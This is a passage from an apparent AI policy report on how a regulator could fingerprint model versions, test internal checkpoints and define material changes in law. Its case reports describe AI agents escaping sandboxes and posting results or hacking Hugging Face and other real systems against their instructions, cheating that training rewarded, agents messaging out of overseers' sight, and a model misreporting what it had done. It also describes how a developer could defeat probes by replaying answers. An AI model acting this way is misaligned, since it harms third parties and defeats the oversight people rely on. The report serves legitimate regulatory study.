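ignoring all other tokens. At an exact tie, the probability is 50%. Suppose that an update moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1 the probability rises only to 51.2%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, so the model now gives practically the same answer every time.

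Their method uses five such prompts and sends each one three times. If an unchanged model chose each of the two tied tokens half the time, all three answers to a prompt would agree by chance in a quarter of cases. That would happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. Fifteen requests can therefore be enough to detect a change that breaks the ties.

The table compares these methods with two older ones. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

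| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Nearly tied tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Comparing generated text, at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

The two papers used somewhat different sets of models and changes, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The differences in cost are large enough to matter, and any regulator could afford the cheaper methods. False alarms are a bigger problem. Checking an endpoint every hour means 8,760 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about nine false alarms per endpoint each year.

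### Results on live services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Without confirmation, some of the 37 could be false alarms.

The method based on nearly tied tokens has better support in one case. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The old name kept working, so a customer who had not read the changelog could easily have missed the switch.

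Even a correct alarm may have a harmless cause. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another host. Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to a different hardware provider. At DeepInfra, nearly every round in November triggered an alarm for the open model Kimi K2, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. None of these methods can determine from the answers alone whether a provider has changed its weights or its machines.

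Fingerprints based on simple prompts could also miss the changes that matter most to AISI. If Anthropic loosened the cyber classifier on Fable 5.2, the reply to "x" would presumably stay the same, since the classifier acts only on requests that look dangerous. To detect the change, a fingerprint would have to include prompts close to the boundary of what the classifier blocks. AISI would also need a baseline from the configuration that the public will use, which it would lack if it had only tested a version with the safeguards off.

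It is unclear how well the cheapest methods would work on frontier models. The experiments with nearly tied tokens used laboratory models of up to 9 billion parameters and live endpoints costing at most $0.50 per million tokens on average. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. In September 2025, possibly for ordinary commercial reasons, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from the GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there more expensive.

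Telling one developer's models from another's is much easier than detecting a small update. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that requests for random bits identified which of five commercial models, each from a different developer, was answering in 87% to 94% of cases with one query, and in all cases with eight. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four open models from their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A regulator trying to tell a checkpoint from its successor faces a task closer to the second.

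### How a developer can defeat the probes

A developer that knows the tester's prompts can keep running the old model just for them. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise these prompts by exact matching or by their similarity to known test questions, send them to the genuine model, and answer other prompts with a cheaper one. It could also store the log probabilities and replay them. The tester would then be comparing the old model with itself, so sending more requests would not help.

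A developer that cannot recognise the prompts could send some requests, chosen at random, to the substitute model. This makes the change harder to detect, but the developer still has to run the genuine model for much of its traffic and loses most of the benefit.

Training a substitute to imitate the original works less well than replaying answers. In *AgentProv* (2026), which fingerprints how models use tools, a fine-tuned substitute passed on the prompts it had trained on but failed on new ones. According to *AgentProv*, exact replay on known prompts is undetectable, so its method relies on private prompts that the auditor replaces regularly. Ristea and Mavroudis would keep some prompts public, so that other researchers can repeat the check, and some private. A change that appeared only on the private prompts would suggest that the developer had adapted to the public set.

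Private prompts lose their value if they look like tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that sends each natural-looking question only once to avoid conspicuous repeats. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* hides its request for random bits inside ordinary tasks, such as a line in a device log, and identification remained accurate. AISI would also have to use ordinary customer accounts, because the developer could serve the tested version to any account it knew belonged to AISI without examining the prompts.

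No one has shown that a frontier developer does any of this, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The risk that a developer will do it is likely to grow, though, if a failed comparison can lead to a legal penalty.

### What a regulator with inside access could see

A regulator with access to OpenAI's deployment records could find out what each system_fingerprint value meant. It could compare weight hashes across servers to see whether 129 fingerprints belonged to one file. For a chatbot, it could find out which snapshot served a given user on a given day. In the Grok case, logs linking each output to a configuration might have identified the version that produced the images, if xAI kept them.

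Inside access would also let the regulator see changes that ordinary prompts rarely reveal, such as a new classifier threshold or a routing rule for one country. It would give the regulator the developer's pre-launch test results. For GPT-4o, those results included expert testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed only after the rollback. A regulator that saw them on 23 April could have asked why nobody had measured sycophancy.

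A log may omit an employee's unauthorised edit to a system prompt, and it cannot list a bug that no one has found. The regulator could check the log against fingerprints it collected from outside. If the model's answers changed on a day with no matching log entry, the regulator could ask the developer for an explanation and then inspect the servers to test it. Leshin and colleagues had to rely on Parasail's explanation that a failed machine had caused the change they detected.

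## Case reports: stronger models used inside a company before release

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and some OpenAI staff were already using it. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI paused this use after the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

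OpenAI once told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating, so a model that OpenAI had never released affected a published result for a competitor's model.

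OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then gave staff limited access again. OpenAI's account gives no sign that it was preparing this model for launch, so a notice triggered by a planned release would probably not have covered it. A notice triggered by internal use would have let AISI test the model. But the problem appeared only during long sessions of real work, so AISI might have missed it too, and would have needed the monitoring records as well as the model.

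### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" of its own were responsible. On 28 July it clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills without the classifiers it uses in public products. Agents that were stuck on difficult tasks got out of their sandboxes and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

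OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the prototype Internal Model 1 and attributes most of the attack to it. Well before the hacking tests, on 12 May (60 days before the break-in), an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent got onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

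A notice triggered by planned release would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype Internal Model 1. METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1, so an outside tester could examine it now only if OpenAI restored it.

The attack led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and "an internal research test model". All three had been safety trained but ran without the classifiers that accompany a public release. The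 Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search later raised the number of incidents from three to four.

The internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. Opus 4.7 had continued after doing the same. Anthropic is cautiously hopeful about this difference but notes that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's description of the internal model suggests that it was an experiment rather than a product being prepared for release. If so, a notice triggered by planned release would have covered Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but missed the internal model, the newest of the three.

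### A cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so a release-based notice would have covered it. The company cancelled the launch in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in describing what it had done. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

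If the notice lapsed when OpenAI cancelled the launch, AISI would lose access to the model just after OpenAI had judged it unfit for the public and while OpenAI was still training it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Her remark does not establish what bar a model has to meet before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

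### The case for testing the most capable version

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate risk because they don't test task-specific versions. A developer trains these models to be as good as possible at something dangerous, such as designing a new bioweapon, to find out how capable they could become. Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and he found little public evidence that it was running them. A commenter who had worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities in 2022 was surprised that this kind of fine-tuning was still not normal practice almost three years later.

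Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at launch, because people keep improving the software that lets it plan and use tools. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. A reasonable minimum may therefore be for a notice to cover the versions a developer already has, since it can hand them over without training anything new.

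How much a task-specific version matters depends on who might misuse the model. Someone who steals the weights or downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it for an attack. A customer of a hosted service usually can't, so a helpful-only variant with good tools better shows the worst that customer could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has given outside testers early checkpoints and models with fewer mitigations, and that hacking and biology testers used models both with and without mitigations. A demand for helpful-only access, which OpenAI has supplied before, would therefore be less of a novelty than a demand for task-specific training.

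Later writers extended the argument from the best variant to the training that produces it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-deployment testing does not adequately manage the risk. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an Apollo Research essay, argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It recommends that outsiders also examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs.

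OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. Testing the last checkpoint could have caught the behaviour, but the training records also help explain where it came from.

The July incidents also show that this kind of testing is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, and the agents attacked real organisations during those tests. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model can do have to run it in the configuration most likely to cause damage, so they need a secure place to test it.

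### Three meanings of "stronger"

A notice that demanded a developer's "strongest" checkpoint would need to define the word. It could mean the checkpoint with the highest test scores, the one with the most training, or the one with the widest permissions inside the company, such as access to the internet or the right to edit important code without approval. These rankings can easily conflict, as in this invented example of three checkpoints from one lineage:

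| Checkpoint | Score on hacking tests | Post-training so far | Internal permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4 weeks | Isolated sandbox only |
| B | 55% | 6 weeks, the last two on safety | None, as nobody uses it yet |
| C | 40% | 2 weeks | Can edit company code and use the internet |

The developer could call any of the three its strongest. A would be the most useful to a thief, B is probably closest to what customers will get, and C could do the most harm on the day of the test.

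The most natural meaning of "stronger" is higher test scores, but the ranking depends on the test. GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger than GPT-6 Astra at finishing tasks and weaker at staying within its instructions. One checkpoint is clearly stronger than another only if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Many pairs will fail that condition, since newer models still do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, as AISI found. Safeguards also complicate the ranking. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6, but the version OpenAI released refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

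Ranking by training is easier to check, because the developer's records show which checkpoint came from which and how much computing each one used. But training includes safety training, which may lower a hacking score, as it does for checkpoint B. Size is no better a guide. OpenAI described Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but more capable, so a rule based on scale would have ranked the two equally.

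Permissions are the measure most closely related to the harm a model can do inside the company, but the developer can change them within minutes and without any training. If the developer gave checkpoint A the same permissions as C, A would become the strongest by two of the three measures. AISI could learn of the change only from the developer's access records.

A notice could ask for the top checkpoint under each meaning instead of choosing one meaning. In the example, this would mean testing three checkpoints, which is manageable if the notice also specifies which tests count.

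### Which checkpoints to test, and when

If AISI had to test every checkpoint, the work would overwhelm it and it would learn little, because each checkpoint usually differs only slightly from the one that soon replaces it.

METR has tried testing at a fixed time instead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time of the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. The developers didn't need to be planning a launch, and saving more checkpoints did not lead to more tests. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the exercise, makes a similar case for testing unreleased models.

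The length of the interval matters. If METR had repeated the exercise after three months, the second round would have run from 16 May to 16 June. Agents in OpenAI's training runs were already leaving messages by then, and they first reached the internet during that period. A six-month interval would have put the second round in mid-August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Even a round in May and June would have helped only if OpenAI had counted a model still in training among its most capable.

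Testing on first internal use avoids the wait. It would have required a test of OpenAI's long-running model before staff relied on it, although a developer could dispute whether a small trial counts as use. For Internal Model 1, the result would depend on whether the developer's own hacking tests count as use. A notice could reasonably combine the two triggers by requiring a test on first internal use and further tests at fixed intervals while that use continues.

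Developers can also object that an unfinished checkpoint gives misleading results, and the early versions of o1 and Claude Opus 4 support this objection. It is a good reason not to judge the product by an early checkpoint's results, but a much weaker reason not to test the checkpoint, because an unfinished model with tools can already do damage. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which another internal OpenAI model, still in training, got round a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

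### Theft, leaks and delay

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to reach it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for calling models and had later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A stolen key for an unreleased helpful-only model would be far more serious, because the thief could use the model without obtaining its weights.

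Evaluators can reduce this risk considerably. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer can also keep the work on its own premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

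None of this stops a researcher from remembering what they saw, and CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Outside testing can also weaken a developer's containment, even if everyone involved is honest. In Anthropic's incidents, its models reached the internet through test environments that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. This is a strong reason to run the most dangerous tests on machines that both the developer and the evaluator have checked.

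The objection about delay is weaker, at least for access alone. METR and Redwood's exercise took place while OpenAI was still expanding the monitoring system they were testing. A notice would hold up development only if the developer had to wait for the results before using or training the model further, and even then the delay should be weighed against the harm of missing a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned frontier training run and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The earlier pause of its long-running model also slowed work inside the company. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI employee Roon as saying that the company took down "a well loved system" at the expense of "internal acceleration". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that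 developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, so the company would find it hard to argue that only launches deserve outside attention.

### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match this.

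According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic first named Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, although Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter.

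OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", including to model checkpoints, source code and training data. The terms are narrower than that promise suggests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give many of the details.

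| Evaluator and developer | What it may examine | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as risk assessment staff can | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | NDTV |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
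| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints and training data, over four months | OpenAI chooses the staff and may withhold information on security or commercial grounds | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models and OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about internal-only models | Mowshowitz |
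| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, and training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The same article reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

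The new terms still go further than those for the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers had six days on site for that investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The first messages between agents had appeared eight weeks earlier. METR's new assessment covers a whole training run, so METR could detect similar early signs if they occur in the run OpenAI has agreed to open.

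Under these agreements, two leading developers now allow outside access to internal checkpoints, which weakens the claim that such access is impractical. But OpenAI still selects most of the models its evaluators see, and the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models would cover a prototype like Internal Model 1. A UK regulator could not learn from Transluce's public reports that such a model existed.

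## Legal texts: how existing rules identify a version and define a change that matters

OpenAI could agree with its evaluators on which models they would examine because those models already existed or were in training. A statute also has to cover models that no one has started to train. Some existing rules define "the model" broadly enough to include its later versions. Others start from one assessed version and require a new assessment when it changes, so they have to define which changes require one.

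### One model from pre-training onwards

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and count anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after launch, as producing another stage of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

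The Commission's "model" is therefore close to a lineage, so a developer cannot escape its duties by renaming or retraining a model. Under the Act, providers should estimate their computing needs before pre-training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training). The Commission can learn of a model while it has only an internal code name. A UK body without such a register would first have to find out which models a developer had.

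The broad definition doesn't settle which version anyone should test, and it covers only some internal use. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used internally in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of a developer's production code might therefore be covered.

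OpenAI's Internal Model 1, the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is a harder case. If it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, it was arguably a version of a model that OpenAI was bringing to market. If it came from a separate run and OpenAI used it only for research, the exclusion probably applied, even though the model was just as dangerous.

The Commission has a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model in the systemic-risk class, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵ operations if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that knew this could use 10²⁶ before reaching the threshold, but one that could not estimate it could use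 only about a thirtieth of that. The threshold never applies to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, points out.

Compute would be a poor general test of material change. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give misaligned answers by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Suppose that each example had 500 tokens, and that the original model had learned from 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The parameters are the same in both runs, so they cancel out:

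fine-tuning compute / original compute ≈ (6,000 × 500) / 15,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 5,000,000.

On these assumptions, the fine-tuning would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to reach the one-third threshold. But the Commission uses the threshold to decide when an outside company should take on a provider's duties, and expects few modifications to reach it at present.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. From 2 August 2026 it can enforce the duties with fines, according to its *General FAQ*.

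### What the EU Code counts as a change

Later versions remain the same model under the guidelines, so something else has to trigger a new assessment. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets out when a new assessment is needed. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety and security chapter.

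Under the chapter, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. In comparisons between two models, it means a single version of each. This definition is a more useful starting point for a notice than a product name, although "most advanced" raises the same difficulty as "strongest".

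Before launch, the developer writes a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use, where these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. Before offering a deliberately changed version of the model on the market, the developer must finish updating the report and complete a full risk assessment.

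Abraham and Bucknall complain that governance frameworks rely on words such as "material" without clearly defining when a developer must reassess a system. This criticism of the threshold is fair, but the Code's examples cover much of the system layer as well as the weights. The examples also include "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do, which the Commons committee's "capabilities, safeguards or use" leaves out.

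It is unclear how the Code would apply to a version that seems to behave better, as Mythos 5.1 did on Anthropic's figures. The Code lists a material change in propensities as an example, and that change could be in either direction. But the main test is whether something has undermined the case for accepting the risk, which a real improvement would not do. The developer makes that judgement first. A UK notice would need to specify whether an apparent improvement counts, since an outside test might find that it was not an improvement.

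The developer must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, even without a known trigger. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its tools and computing budget) have not changed, if it will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

### Comparison with a model already assessed

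The last exception is an attempt to say when old results still apply. The developer first chooses a reference model. It must know the model well, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. To count as similarly safe or safer for a given risk, the new model must then meet three conditions:

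1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

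The second condition is hard to apply literally. If a developer ran ten independent benchmarks on two identical models, the second model would score higher on about half of them by chance. The chance that it scored no higher on any of the ten would be about 1 in 1,000, ignoring ties. Most cases therefore depend on the size of the permitted margin. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls the margin of error "negligible", but also tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty.

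Small gains could also add up. Suppose each of five successive versions scores two percentage points higher than the one before, and the developer treats each gain as minor. If each version completes a full assessment and becomes the reference for the next, the last will score eight points above the first, even though no single comparison showed more than a minor gain. A rule based on comparison could prevent this by always comparing a new version with the last one that outsiders tested.

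### Access for evaluators under the Code

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions on the market, to their recorded reasoning where available, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. It need not do so for a similarly safe or safer model. The developer cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

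This gives evaluators a helpful-only variant if one exists, but the duty starts from versions on the market, so it does not cover a stronger internal checkpoint. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office covers more. It must describe the versions that the developer has released or that anyone is using, and explain how the model has helped to develop or evaluate other models. The report does not give the regulator the versions themselves.

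The Code also calls for outside evaluation as part of the risk assessment. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives two exceptions: the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. This is guidance on how long evaluators need, and it does not entitle a government to delay a launch. A UK statute that adopted the figure would need a rule for when the developer replaces the checkpoint during that period. If the period never restarted, a developer could supply an early checkpoint on the first day and the release candidate on the nineteenth.

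### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define "substantially", so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies, and the state's Attorney General can challenge that decision later.

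Someone who reads the phrase as referring to the amount of training might leave out a small fine-tune that greatly changes behaviour, while someone who thinks it refers to effects would have to measure them. It is also uncertain whether "version" covers a change of classifier, because the Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

The Act separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Such a duty could have covered OpenAI's long-running model before anyone planned a launch, but the state would have received a summary from OpenAI rather than testing the model itself. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so the same uncertainty probably arises there.

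### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The private member's bill before the UK Parliament identifies systems by what they can do rather than by version. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It has little chance of becoming law. Such bills rarely succeed, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

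ControlAI's published draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban systems that could seriously damage UK security because they can defeat or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would also restrict progress towards such systems in four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An improvement in one of these skills is "material" if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it meaningful on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers could set test thresholds, but these would count only as evidence of whether an improvement is material.

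That definition covers any version with the relevant skill, whatever its name, and would still apply to systems trained by methods not yet invented. Its weakness is that a regulator often has to test a system to know whether it is covered. The draft partly solves this by giving inspectors access to "any AI system", with its interfaces and tools, when they check compliance or reasonably suspect certain offences. Inspectors could forbid the developer to watch or record the test, which would help keep the questions secret.

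The draft also provides for preservation notices, which would bar a company from deleting or altering specified systems or data. A regulator could use one to keep a checkpoint available while it decided whether to test it. No published version of the access proposals described so far addresses this need as directly.

The draft covers less than "any AI system" suggests. Its offences apply only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in the UK, though they can also cover someone who directs that activity from abroad. An inspector's powers depend largely on entering premises. None of the leading American developers trains its models in Britain, so an inspector could examine a model on UK servers but would have difficulty reaching a checkpoint in California.

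### Techniques from other kinds of regulation

**Reassessment before a change.** Under the Online Safety Act 2023, an online service must carry out a new risk assessment before making a significant change to any aspect of its design or operation. This duty would suit changes to classifiers, routing and system prompts, because a company can usually describe these before making them. It would suit training less well, because a developer can describe the data it will use but often cannot know the effect until it has trained the model. The assessment would then have to come after training and before anyone used the model. The provider also decides which changes are significant, and may misjudge them. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering to be fairly subtle.

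**Advance warning.** The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 lets the Home Secretary issue a notice requiring telecoms and postal operators to warn of planned changes that could make it harder for the authorities to obtain data. The notice lists the kinds of change covered, so operators do not have to judge which changes matter. The duty to warn does not in itself let the minister stop a change. AISI could use such warnings to reserve staff for a test. However, the list may not cover techniques that developers adopt after it is written, and a frontier developer that trains continuously could send so many warnings that AISI could not tell which ones mattered.

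UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates in vehicles, uses an identification number called the RXSWIN. The manufacturer assigns one to the software relevant to a particular approval, such as the approval for steering. If an update requires an extension of that approval or a new one, the manufacturer must change the number. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with data for checking that the files are intact. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and compare it with the register.

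This combines the precision of a content hash with a judgement about which changes matter. Routine updates can change the files without changing the number, which avoids the many mismatches a hash alone would produce. But it depends on engineers being able to say which software affects which approved function, and nobody can yet divide a model's weights that way. For example, an engineer who classified Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code as "coding only" would have missed its effect on other subjects and wrongly kept the old approval number.

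When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for future changes to it. The plan describes each intended change, the tests it must pass, and its likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a plan could allow a company to retrain its tumour-detection software on images from new scanners as long as the software's accuracy stays above a set level.

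Of the four techniques, this would save AISI and developers the most repeated work. A developer could agree in advance how to compress a model or tighten a classifier, and which tests would show that nothing important had changed. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test against. A plan for GPT-4o written in early 2025 would probably have contained no test for sycophancy, because OpenAI's own launch process had none. Agreed plans are therefore safer for narrow technical changes than for open-ended post-training.

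| Rule | What the duty attaches to | What change counts | Who decides first | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (European Commission) | The model from pre-training onwards | None starts a new model if the developer makes it; for others, one using over a third of the original compute | Provider or modifier | Yes, if essential to an outside service or if it affects people's rights |
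| EU Code (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) | The versions that together create the risk | One that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Developer | In reports, but not for evaluators' access after release |
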